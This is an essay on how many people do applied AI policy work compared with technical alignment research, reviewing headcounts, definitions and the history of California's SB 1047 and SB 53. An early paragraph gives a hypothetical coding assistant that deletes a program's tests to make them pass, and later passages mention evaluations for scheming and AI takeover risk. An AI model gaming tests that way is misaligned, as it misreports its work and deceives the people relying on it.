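# How many people do applied AI policy work, and is the field understaffed compared with technical alignment?

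## Background: the question and why people ask it

People who want to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly do one of two kinds of work. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI policy work is deciding, and helping others decide, what rules governments and companies should follow when they build and use these systems. Both fields are small compared with the AI industry, and both have grown so fast that headcounts become outdated within a year or two. Published figures for the number of people in AI policy range from a handful to several hundred, and much of that range comes from differences in how the field is defined.

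### What the two fields do

Alignment research addresses the gap between what people ask an AI system to do and what they want from it. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to make a program's tests pass, and the assistant learns that deleting the tests is quicker than fixing the program. An alignment researcher would try to find out how often this happens, why the training rewarded it, and what change would stop it without making the assistant useless. The worry is that a similar gap in a far more capable system, one that people could no longer supervise properly, would do irreversible damage. Robert Wiblin, writing in 2017 for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, described technical research as work in mathematics and AI on this control problem. His example was Paul Christiano, a mathematics student who moved to Berkeley to learn about the subject, wrote about it independently,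 and got a job at OpenAI because of that work.

Most headcounts use a wider category, technical AI safety, which includes alignment, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do), robustness and security. So when someone compares policy with "alignment", the technical figure usually includes people in all of these areas.

The most useful early definition of AI policy comes from Brundage's 2017 careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which calls it "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". Brundage preferred "societal" to "governmental" because companies and other bodies also make many of the decisions. A typical job is analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. An analyst there might spend a month studying whether a ban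 on selling certain chips abroad would slow a rival country or just push it to make its own, and the next month explaining the answer to congressional staff. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* cites CSET as a model because its researchers began working on export controls in 2019, when the topic was niche, and were ready to testify to Congress when lawmakers became interested.

Brundage's definition also covers many issues that people in this debate do not have in mind, such as liability for driverless cars, drone rules and biased algorithms. He called these short-term issues, and used "long-term" for issues that arise only, or much more sharply, once AI is far more advanced. He guessed that less than 10% of AI policy work concerned long-term issues. If people were divided roughly as the work was, a count of everyone in AI policy in 2017 would have been more than ten times as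 large as a count of those working on long-term issues, where he saw the shortage. Brundage admitted that the distinction was not very solid, and that some "long-term" issues might arise sooner than many expected.

The interest in long-term issues has a philosophical source. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority, and the people who first asked how many work in AI policy mostly held it. They cared about effects of AI that, in the words of *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI*, would reach "many future generations" and not just the present one or the next. (Nobody has to be a longtermist to worry about advanced AI. A catastrophe within the lifetime of people now alive would be bad enough.)

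This history affected how people count the field. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an overview published by late January 2022, defines its field partly by motive. It covers work to shape norms, laws and institutions for AI by people who care about the very long run. A commenter pointed out that very few CSET staff would qualify, though the overview included CSET in its list of organisations. A count by motive can include one analyst and exclude another who does the same work.

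### Who asks, and what depends on the answer

Career advisers ask this question most often. 80,000 Hours has considered AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, and much of its advice is about which job a given person should take to work on it. In *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* (80,000 Hours, 2018), it advised readers to pick two to four global problems, identify the bottlenecks that hold back progress on each, look for careers that would relieve them, and then weigh personal fit and try to quantify the likely impact. Its list of ten "priority paths" put AI policy and strategy first and technical AI safety research second.

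A headcount helps people choose both a problem to work on and a field within it. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale, solvability and neglectedness, and a headcount helps to measure neglectedness, which means how few resources a problem receives. Its 2017 profile scored AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 4 out of 8 for solvability and 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, basing the last score on a budget of about $10 million a year. Neglectedness counts in a problem's favor because of diminishing returns. Wiblin argued that, with so little work done, newcomers could still make the easiest and most useful discoveries. Within AI, someone who could do either applied policy or technical alignment also wants to know which field is shorter of people.

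The stakes are fairly high for that person. 80,000 Hours warns that most of the paths it recommends are hard to enter and that people commonly spend years building skills first. A doctorate in machine learning and a run of jobs in Congress each take years, and neither is easy to put to use in the other field. For many others the comparison hardly matters. Wiblin thought technical research suited people who could complete a PhD in a quantitative subject at a top-20 programme, which excludes most people regardless of which field is more understaffed.

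Funders face the same choice with money. A foundation can pay for another policy fellowship or another group of alignment researchers, and it wants to know which would do more good. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an early example of a large funder's approach. It is a "shallow investigation", a brief look at an area to decide whether it deserves a longer one. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so agreement between the two about where people are needed is weaker evidence than agreement between independent organizations would be.

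People choosing between the two fields also ask this question, as do people trying to persuade them. Much of the argument takes place among effective altruists (EAs), members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money. The EA post *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical research* argues that more people should test their fit for the work, partly because only 100 to 200 people did it full time, which made the path "extremely neglected." The author later added a note that policy had come to seem more tractable and alignment research less so, a change that was not prompted by a new headcount.

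### Counting in full-time equivalents

Anyone counting the people in a field has to decide how to count part-timers. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, which aimed to measure research capacity rather than headcount, gives the example of two researchers who each work 20 hours a week and together count as one FTE.

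Full-time equivalents (FTEs) suit laboratories better than governments because they measure time, which is a loose guide to influence in policy work. A researcher on an alignment team plausibly spends the whole week on alignment, while a civil servant with a technology brief might spend one day in five on AI. Five such officials add up to one FTE. Spread across five departments, they may have more say over what happens than one full-time specialist, or less if none of them ever learns the subject properly.

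### The early figures

The field began very small. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts total spending at $1.75 million in 2014 and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) described work on the risks as "mostly neglected", with funding well under $10 million a year. In 2017 Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on how to make AI safe, including both technical and non-technical work, and that over 100 times as much money went into speeding AI up as into making it safe.

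The claim that policy was the more understaffed of the two fields dates from the same year. Brundage wrote in his guide that technical research had grown dramatically, and that policy and strategy, which he thought just as important, had become relatively more neglected as a result. Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, also told Brundage that he often met very able people who wanted to do this work but found few groups hiring. Brundage advised them to apply widely and take posts in neighbouring areas. A field can badly need people and still have more applicants than jobs if nobody has yet created the posts.

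A year later Allan Dafoe, who directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, offered an explanation for the gap in an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Several people at a conference had told him that AI strategy was where technical safety had been two years before. He thought it lagged because AI researchers saw the problem first and naturally started on the technical side, while social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology and noticed later. His own centre had "almost a dozen" people. If Dafoe was right, the imbalance was partly a matter of timing and should shrink.

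The comparison people still repeat comes from 80,000 Hours' career review of AI policy. Todd (2021), in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, wrote that there was "perhaps a community of 20–50 full-time researchers" in technical AI safety, against "only a handful" who focused on strategic issues or worked in AI policy with a long-term perspective. He did not explain how he arrived at either number. He judged the non-technical work equally important and more neglected.

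Both figures probably describe the field as it was in about 2018 or 2019, although Todd's post is dated 9 November 2021. The text comes from more than one period. Someone must have edited it after it was posted, because it mentions that Dafoe's old centre was hiring "as of December 2021". But it also calls CSET "a new think tank", which would have been natural in 2019 and odd by the end of 2021. The numbers fit the earlier date better too. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, published in August 2022, 80,000 Hours counted around 300 people, about two-thirds of them technical. If 20–50 had been right in November 2021, the technical field would have had to grow to between four and ten times its size in nine months. Looser definitions could explain some of that growth, but probably not all of it. On the policy side, *The longtermist AI governance landscape* gave a rough guess of 60 people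 within three months of Todd's post, which is too many to call a handful.

Even for those years "a handful" looks low. Dafoe's centre alone had nearly a dozen people in 2018, and according to Todd's own review, until recently a newcomer needed to become one of the top 30 or so researchers quickly to have a chance of entering the field. The figure also covers only researchers, so it leaves out anyone who was drafting rules in a ministry or advising a member of Congress. 80,000 Hours saw the most room for more people in those jobs. Todd thought policy positions could absorb hundreds, and an 80,000 Hours article on careers in US AI policy also described room for hundreds. The famous comparison is probably right that long-term policy research had fewer people than technical safety at the time, but it was close to useless from the start as a count of applied policy work.

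Both numbers are long out of date because the field has grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work.

### Three questions that need separate answers

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton and 80,000 Hours, 2023) revised the organisation's worldwide estimate, and a reader replied by asking how many people there ought to be, which a headcount cannot answer. Hilton had spent only about two days on the revision because he thought a better number would not change anyone's decision. He was surely right about decisions that rank AI against other global problems, where an error of a factor of two hardly matters. But such an error matters a lot when choosing between policy and technical work. When the two totals are 500 and 600, moving one mid-sized category of staff from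 one to the other can change which is larger.

The number of people who do applied AI policy work depends heavily on whether the count includes civil servants, company staff and part-timers. The count alone doesn't show whether the field is understaffed, since a field of 500 could have useful work for only 50 people or for 5,000. "Understaffed" has several meanings, and most of them depend on what one more person would achieve. Comparing policy with technical alignment requires evidence about both, because policy could be badly short of people while technical work was even shorter, and someone able to do either would then have reason to choose the technical job.

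## Applied policy work and strategy research

The simplest way to decide who counts as doing applied AI policy work is to look at the purpose of the work. Applied work targets a particular decision by a government or a company, so the person doing it can say who will decide and roughly what the choice is. AI strategy research addresses broad questions, such as how AI may develop and which outcomes to aim for, without a particular decision in view. Policy research falls between the two. It compares or designs specific rules and institutions, and it becomes applied once somebody is choosing among them.

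### From an open question to an enforced rule

An idea usually needs seven kinds of work before it becomes a rule that companies obey: strategy research, policy research, drafting, advocacy, an official decision, implementation and enforcement. One such idea is that companies should have to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) for dangerous abilities before release.

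Strategy researchers study questions such as whether testing before release is the right thing to require, which isn't obvious. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gave the example of how policy implications differ between a world where AI improves steadily and one where it jumps from roughly present abilities to far beyond human ones. Testing looks much better in the steady world, because the results for each model give some warning about the next. After a sudden jump, a company might run a dangerous system internally long before it considers releasing it, so a test at the point of release would come too late.

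If the answer favours testing, policy researchers then work out what sort of testing rule would be best, including which models need tests and whether companies, a government laboratory or an independent firm should run them. Researchers often propose a threshold based on how much computation went into training, and then argue about where to set it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* is a typical paper at this stage. It sets out four approaches to developing tests, compares their advantages, and proposes criteria for choosing among them.

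Drafting turns the preferred design into binding legal text. The drafter has to define "frontier model" tightly enough that a company can't avoid the rules by renaming its product, give an agency the power to demand access, and set deadlines and penalties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill of this kind, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) describes the bill as requiring companies to evaluate frontier systems before deployment for loss of control and for scheming (roughly, hiding their real aims from their supervisors), with penalties attached.

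Advocates then have to persuade legislators to vote for it. They meet congressional staff, suggest questions for hearings, write open letters and talk to the press. Much of this work is very basic. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, described it in a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). He recalled a meeting in February 2025 with a Representative who did not know that people can't just look inside a large language model and read how it works. A legislator who believes that developers can do this has little reason to support compulsory tests.

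The official decision may be a vote in a legislature or a regulation from an agency. A company can also choose to test its models before release, though it can change its mind later. Implementation comes next and can be most of the work. An agency has to hire people who can run the tests, get access to the models, and decide which results should stop a release. Finally, enforcement means checking whether companies comply and acting when they don't. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* warns that the European Union's AI Act may lead to no meaningful penalties even where companies plainly break it. Its author, who runs CeSIA, a French think tank that lobbies for AI safety, thinks this has already happened with the EU's Digital Services Act for social media. He grants that the European Commission has some reason to be careful, since formal enforcement can turn a cooperating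 company into an adversary.

Real proposals skip steps and return to earlier ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order required federal agencies to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities without settling what a good evaluation was, so officials had to do much of the policy research afterwards. Other proposals stall. People have long advocated mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus by post, and the American AI Action Plan mentions it, but screening was still not mandatory in mid-2026.

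Green-Lowe sorts the same activities by how far they are from the goal of changing AI developers' incentives. Officials who make and enforce rules are at level 0, perhaps with auditors, insurers and technical standards committees. Advocates are at level 1. Drafters, pollsters and people who survey existing laws are at level 2. Comments on other people's proposals and new ideas that nobody has drafted are at level 3, and general analysis and forecasting are at level 4.

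Green-Lowe's levels measure how many other people must act before a piece of work has any effect, which is not quite the same as whether the work is applied. An analyst who criticises the computation threshold in a live bill does applied work by the rule above, because there is a committee to decide on the bill, but is three levels away from the goal on his scale. He puts *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* at level 4, with work that many people would call strategy research, because the paper doesn't recommend that any particular politician do anything.

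### Earlier ways of drawing the line

80,000 Hours divided the field into research and implementation, which its 2021 career review treated as overlapping activities of the same experts. Brundage's definition four years earlier had also included both analysis and practice. The review advised newcomers to spend their first few years learning the issues, meeting people and doing research rather than pushing for a specific proposal, because the area is so complicated that it is easy to make things worse by accident. A civil servant who took that advice would have had a policy job but done hardly any applied AI work in those years.

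Carrick Flynn made the fullest case for this kind of caution in an essay of 27 September 2017 about careers in AI policy and strategy. Flynn, who recruited staff for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and managed its AI strategy programme, argued that implementation was mostly stalled and would stay stalled until a few people had untangled the basic questions. He called this work "disentanglement research" and gave the philosopher Nick Bostrom as an example of someone good at it. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Disentanglement research* still uses his definition, which is work in a "pre-paradigmatic" area, where people have not yet properly defined the concepts, questions and methods.

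Flynn argued, roughly, that good policy for advanced AI depends on questions such as whether one actor or several will end up with the most capable systems, how arms races start, and how openly researchers should publish. Nobody had good answers, so nobody knew whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up a national AI laboratory, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. He thought guessing was worse than waiting because policy is hard to reverse. A group that has just lobbied a law through can't easily ask for the opposite, and it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He thought only three or four recommendations to governments were safe, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

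This left most people who wanted to help with no direct work to do yet. Flynn said that even extremely talented people would struggle to contribute directly, because disentanglement was a rare skill and the only sign of it he knew was having done it before. He advised everyone else to build skills, find positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, and be ready to act quickly once the direction was clear.

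Policy research, which compares possible mechanisms before anyone carries one out, fell between Flynn's two categories. Jade Leung asked where it belonged when she commented on a draft. Dafoe divided the work more finely, using the analogy of building a new city. Some people study the price and strength of steel (the technical landscape). Others work out what developers, residents and businesses want and where they will clash (politics), draw up an ideal masterplan (governance), or write the policies for building the city (policy).

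Flynn's reviewers disagreed about how many well-defined questions people could already answer. The more damaging objection came from a reader who claimed an inside view of policymaking and argued that governments would not wait for the strategists. China had published a national AI plan a few months before, and Washington think tanks were starting AI programmes. If careful people held back, less careful people would write the rules and gain the reputation and contacts to influence the next set. The reader added that people could learn from early, reversible mistakes while the stakes were still low.

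### What has changed since 2017

The reader was right that governments would not wait. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that US state legislatures had passed a record number of AI bills, even as federal policy moved toward deregulation, and that the number of countries with formal AI strategies was still growing. Officials now have to make decisions about AI whether or not the basic questions are settled, so applied workers have plenty to do.

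The field also has many more concrete proposals than it used to. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers proposed, often years ago, but nobody has drafted in detail or taken to legislators. He accepts that a new field needs some abstract research before advocacy can begin, but thinks AI governance has finished that stage. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* goes further and argues that people already know enough to act. It quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who once thought that reducing the risk of misaligned AI would take a deep new insight. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would remove much of the risk, if companies had the time or willingness to carry them out. One reader doubted that existing practices were good enough, and the author agreed that nobody yet knows how to align a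 superintelligence.

Flynn's worry about locking in a mistake persists. Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, holds that a bias toward action produces bad rules that are hard to undo. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* replies that the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, it argues, the risk of doing nothing is far greater than the risk of a bad rule. This doesn't fully answer Flynn. If the danger is that great, a rule that made an arms race more likely would be terrible too, and knowing that the stakes are high isn't enough to identify which rules would have that effect. The paper seems to accept some of this, since its author would like to fund research that might prove him wrong.

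On balance, Flynn's general claim that applied work must wait is out of date, and his essay is now labeled "No longer endorsed". The claim still seems right for decisions that are very hard to reverse, such as founding a national AI project. Governments have less reason to wait before learning to test models well, because that skill will probably be useful under most views about how AI will develop, and they can change the tests later.

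The old advice may still affect the headcounts. Some of the people who took it presumably went into government and kept AI as a side interest until the time came to work on it. A count based on the websites of AI governance organisations would miss them, even if they now work almost entirely on AI.

### Hard cases

A think-tank researcher might spend most of the year on a general report about international agreements and two weeks briefing ministers on a testing bill. Only the two weeks are applied work, so this person counts as about 0.04 of an FTE. But if the ministers had asked for the report because they were about to negotiate an agreement, nearly the whole year would count, even if the job title and the text of the report were the same.

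This is common at GovAI, the centre that Dafoe once directed. Its 2025 annual report describes its researchers' work on frameworks for third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside body checks whether a company is following the rules it is supposed to follow. Designing these reviews is clearly applied policy work if a company or regulator is deciding whether to adopt them, and policy research if nobody is. Many of the staff are called Research Scholars or Research Fellows, and those titles don't show which kind of work they do.

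Green-Lowe suggests a stricter test for researchers who believe they influence policy, asking which officials they have spoken to this month and whether any of them promised to do something differently. This is a good test of whether the work is having an effect, but a poor test of whether it is applied. A response to an agency's request for information is aimed at a decision, and is therefore applied work, even if it reaches only a junior official who skims it for filing.

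A scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute who tests whether a new model can help somebody make a biological weapon does almost the same daily work as an evaluator at a private organisation such as METR or Apollo Research. Both write prompts, build test environments and measure what the model does. The scientist's work is applied policy work if a minister will use the result or a company will use it to decide on a release, implementation if a law requires the test, and technical AI safety research if the aim is just to find better ways of measuring models. One person may easily do both applied policy work and technical research in a week, so adding up separate lists of policy and technical staff could count that person twice.

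Engineers who work on verifying compliance are similarly hard to classify. They might design chips that enforce limits on where a buyer can use them, or software that lets auditors examine a model without learning the company's secrets. They might also build platforms that let outside researchers study a model while its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stay with the developer, so that restricting the release of weights does less to hinder research. People in the field often call this work technical AI governance, and it needs chip designers, cryptographers and security engineers far more than people who enjoy politics. Governments already restrict chip exports, so an engineer who helps to enforce those controls is doing applied work. An engineer who builds verification tools for a treaty that no government has proposed is closer to policy research. Those tools may be more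 useful in the end, since negotiators might never propose the treaty without a way to verify compliance.

Company policy staff raise a different problem, because not all of them are trying to reduce risk. Some write the internal rules for testing and release, which is applied work aimed at a company's decisions. Others lobby governments, sometimes against compulsory testing. The definition of applied work doesn't exclude these lobbyists, and there are a lot of them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Someone counting the people who are trying to reduce the risks from advanced AI can reasonably leave out most industry lobbyists, but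 should make that judgment about their aims openly and separately from the definition of applied work.

### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

In May 2025, Green-Lowe published the best-known count that tries to separate these kinds of work. He looked for people working on AI governance in the United States, mainly on the websites of organisations he knew from three years in the field, with some help from LinkedIn. He classed people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. He put managers in the same group as their staff or split them evenly between the two, and divided support staff by their organisation's mix of research and advocacy. He counted anyone who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance as half a person.

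He found 202.5 FTE researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He had made snap judgments about who worked on AI governance, so he expected some mistakes, but he was confident that the true ratio by his method was between 3 and 4.

Green-Lowe's count leaves out many people. He excluded government employees, because they aren't supposed to advocate particular policies, and professors with no tie to a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group. He also excluded most students, technical alignment researchers, organisations that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences, and people who want to leave AI entirely to individual companies. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI capabilities, and the ten at his own organisation, CAIP. CAIP had failed to get money from most of the big AI safety funders, and he expected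 its staff would soon need jobs in other fields.

The last two exclusions roughly cancel out. Adding Epoch's staff to the researchers would raise the ratio to 4.0, adding CAIP's to the advocates would lower it to 3.1, and doing both would give 3.4. Leaving out Britain has a larger effect. Green-Lowe thought it made the ratio too low, because he knew of large groups of researchers there and no similar group of British advocates lobbying Washington. He named GovAI with 32 research positions, Apollo Research with 20 and the Center on Long-Term Risk with 12. Including them would raise the ratio to 4.8. But Apollo, which accounts for nearly a third of those positions, tests AI models, and many people would call its staff technical.

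Green-Lowe also considered researchers who do some advocacy themselves. He supposed that 200 researchers each spend 10% of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professionals, who get more practice and have better contacts. That takes away 20 researchers and adds the equivalent of 10 advocates, leaving about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still almost three to one. But this calculation discounts the hours for effectiveness only when adding them to advocacy, not when subtracting them from research. Without that discount, all 20 FTEs would move to advocacy and the ratio would be about 2.4 to one. The 10% is also a guess. If researchers spent a quarter of their time on advocacy, there would be only about 1.4 FTEs of research for each FTE of advocacy.

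Green-Lowe kept his list of names and organisations private, so readers can't check his classifications from what he published. He did this because some groups in Washington prefer not to be known as AI safety organisations. He thinks they are mistaken, but didn't want an argument about it to distract from his main point. He offered to show the list, case by case, to people with a particular concern, after a video call if he didn't know them. He also said that the list took him only a few hours to make and that anyone could repeat the exercise. He had a stake in the result, because he was raising money for an advocacy group and arguing that the field should have more advocates than researchers. This doesn't make his numbers wrong, but they depend on many small judgments, so a second person's list would be useful.

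The bigger difficulty in counting applied workers is that Green-Lowe's "researchers" include policy analysts, some of whom do applied work such as designing rules for a particular bill, drafting text or advising officials. So 55.75 is a count of advocates, and the number of applied workers at the organisations he covered must be higher, though it can't exceed the total of 258.25. Green-Lowe believes that most AI governance research is very abstract and doesn't comment on a particular law. If researchers divide in the same way as their papers, fewer than half of them do applied work, and the number of applied workers is below about 157. His evidence is a handful of papers he picked as examples, so this narrower range is shaky.

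The ratio has since taken on a life of its own. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives it as about 3.6 researchers per advocate, and a footnote cites Green-Lowe's 202.5 and 55.75. It is the same count reused a year later, and adds no new evidence. The post's summary also describes the ratio as one for "US AI safety", which is too broad, since Green-Lowe left out technical alignment researchers. (He has another ratio of nearly four to one, which is easy to confuse with this one. It compares people with research backgrounds to people with political experience on the staff of five AI safety funders.)

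The same post says that only about a fifth of the roughly 500 people in non-technical AI safety are "knocking on doors" and the rest are doing research. The 500 is a worldwide figure from the 2025 field growth analysis, but the fifth is evidently Green-Lowe's figure for the United States. Together they would imply about 100 advocates worldwide, but nobody has counted them, and Green-Lowe's remarks about Britain suggest that the share varies a good deal between countries.

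## What makes policy work relevant and high-quality

Counting only "high-quality applied AI policy work" adds two filters to a headcount of applied workers. The first is relevance, or whether the work bears on the problem in view, which here is severe risk from advanced AI. A lawyer who spends the year on a copyright bill for musicians does applied AI policy work, but people worried about an AI takeover rarely have her in mind. The second is quality, which excludes people such as an advocate who works on the right bill but does it badly. Relevance is fairly easy to judge once people agree on how broadly to define it, but nobody has a good way to measure quality across a whole field.

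### Which risks count

California's SB 53, a law on frontier models that passed in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" in a way that works well as a narrow test of relevance. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, explains that such a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Biased hiring software, privacy violations, lost jobs and copyright infringement fall outside this definition, however many people they hurt.

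Including them makes the count much larger. The law firm Latham & Watkins reported in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws that year. If each took about as much work as SB 53, counting everyone who worked on any of them would give a total over ten times as large as for SB 53 alone. The choice would change even a count of SB 53's supporters. The committee listed 54 organisations in favour, of which roughly 15 are recognisably AI safety groups. The others include unions, privacy campaigners, child-safety groups and a few start-ups.

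The narrow reading fits the decision most people want the count for. Someone deciding whether to work on policy for AI-assisted bioweapons learns little from the number of copyright lawyers, who are unlikely to take up the same problem. People can also support the same bill with different aims. Dean Ball pointed out that some backers of SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, dismissed the possibility of a catastrophe and simply disliked AI.

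However, the problems overlap more than the narrow test suggests. The committee's analysis takes its categories from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by nearly 100 experts, which classes both bias and loss of control as "malfunctions". A state agency that learns to investigate a biased model is probably better prepared to investigate a dangerous one. Some harms could also be severe without any single incident having 50 victims. According to the analysis, AI propaganda at scale could undermine democratic institutions, but someone working on that problem would fail SB 53's test.

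It seems best to apply the filter to hours of work, and to ask whether those hours could plausibly change the chance of severe harm. A union lobbyist's three weeks on SB 53 would then count, and her six months on actors' voice rights would not. This leaves a real disagreement about propaganda and mass unemployment, so anyone publishing a count should say which way they went. (Industry lobbyists pass this filter too, so leaving them out remains a separate step.)

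### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is a useful test of the quality filter because its history is unusually well documented. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit.

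The New York Times traced the idea for SB 1047 to "A.I. salons" that Wiener attended in San Francisco. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten based mostly on anonymous supporters, adds that its author's ex-girlfriend had explained AI risk to Wiener in his office. The post also credits Economic Security Project Action with CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that was combined with the safety provisions in a single bill.

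The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition. He then asked three academics and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert working group on frontier models. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. The report recommended transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but didn't endorse any bill.

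Wiener's office had already introduced a placeholder bill for a second attempt in January. Its sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a group that develops and promotes state AI safety laws. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy*, the governor's office largely stayed out until August and then brokered the final terms. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse the bill (KQED, *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). Legislators amended it on 2 and 5 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

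The final law is much weaker than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects some whistleblowers and sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute.

### Signs of good work

Adoption of a proposal is the most obvious sign of quality, since applied work aims to change a decision, but it depends a lot on timing. Judged by adoption, the SB 1047 campaigners had failed in October 2024, but a year later much of the same coalition and groundwork had produced a law. A proposal can also lose important parts before it is adopted. The working group had stressed independent evaluation, and an earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Transformer's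 *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the remaining enforcement as "more 'trust' than 'verify'". A researcher who spent two years designing AI audits could truthfully say she influenced the bill, although the final law doesn't require any audits.

Repeated requests for advice from officials are probably a better sign. Busy people don't usually call back an adviser who wasted their time, and this measure gives the adviser some credit even if the bill dies. But officials also call people who are famous, nearby or likely to agree with them. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* raised a similar concern about Newsom turning to Li, who had written against SB 1047 and founded an AI company backed by one of the bill's main opponents. The concern was reasonable, but the post was too pessimistic about Newsom's committee, whose report became the template for SB 53. A request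 for advice therefore isn't proof of quality, though an adviser chosen for political reasons can still do good work.

Peers can judge things that outsiders can't, such as whether a draft has an obvious loophole. In a small field, though, the best-informed judges have often worked on what they are judging. Scott Singer, one of the two lead writers of the working group's report, also co-wrote *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which called the new law a blueprint. Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley reviewed the draft report, and *What They Are Saying*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, later quoted her in support of the bill. Both are experts and may well be right, but a survey of peers would partly measure how people feel about their own project.

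Publication is a weak sign for applied work because so much of it is private or unsigned. One expert told 80,000 Hours, "I'd rather you meet 50 people in DC than write 50 pages." A publication count would also miss work like the committee's analysis of SB 53, which runs to 29 pages, compares the bill with SB 1047 and a similar New York bill, and covers the arguments on both sides. The only sign of who wrote it is a line at the end naming John Bennett, a member of the committee's staff. In other cases, publication gives too much credit. The working group's report has 23 named authors, whose contributions by its own account ranged from first drafts to editorial review, and a simple count would treat them all alike.

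Seniority is a good guide to who can get a meeting, which matters in policy, but a weaker guide to who did the work. The working group's leaders were a university dean, the president of a think tank and the co-director of a research institute, while the lead writers were two less senior people. A count of only senior people would also have missed Encode Justice in its early years, since teenagers founded it.

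Repeated requests from several unconnected officials would be the most informative single sign of these. They are also among the hardest to track, because neither officials nor advisers publish records of them.

### How unevenly influence is spread

Research on American politics suggests that influence varies between people, which makes quality matter more for a headcount, though most of this research studies organisations. In the Sunlight Foundation's *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (2014), the political scientist Matt Grossmann reported that policy historians had credited nearly 300 interest groups with at least one policy change since 1945. Fewer than 10% of those groups were credited with three or more. The 300 exclude groups with no credited change, so influence across all interest groups must be even more concentrated.

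These figures suggest that adoption is an unreliable sign of quality. More than 90% of the successful groups got credit only once or twice in about 60 years, so one success is weak evidence that a group will have another. Historians may also exaggerate the role of groups that were already famous. Grossmann found that an organisation's age and the size of its political staff best predicted which groups became prominent, so staff numbers do seem to matter to some extent.

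Lobbying is also very uneven. Lincoln (2020), in *Power Law Lobbying*, found that a few American firms account for most lobbying spending, and that mean spending among firms that lobby is about five times the median. He also cites earlier work by Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech, in which a tenth of issues attracted more than 60% of lobbying and the least popular half attracted under 3%. An advocate may therefore face almost no competition on a neglected issue but be one of hundreds on a popular one.

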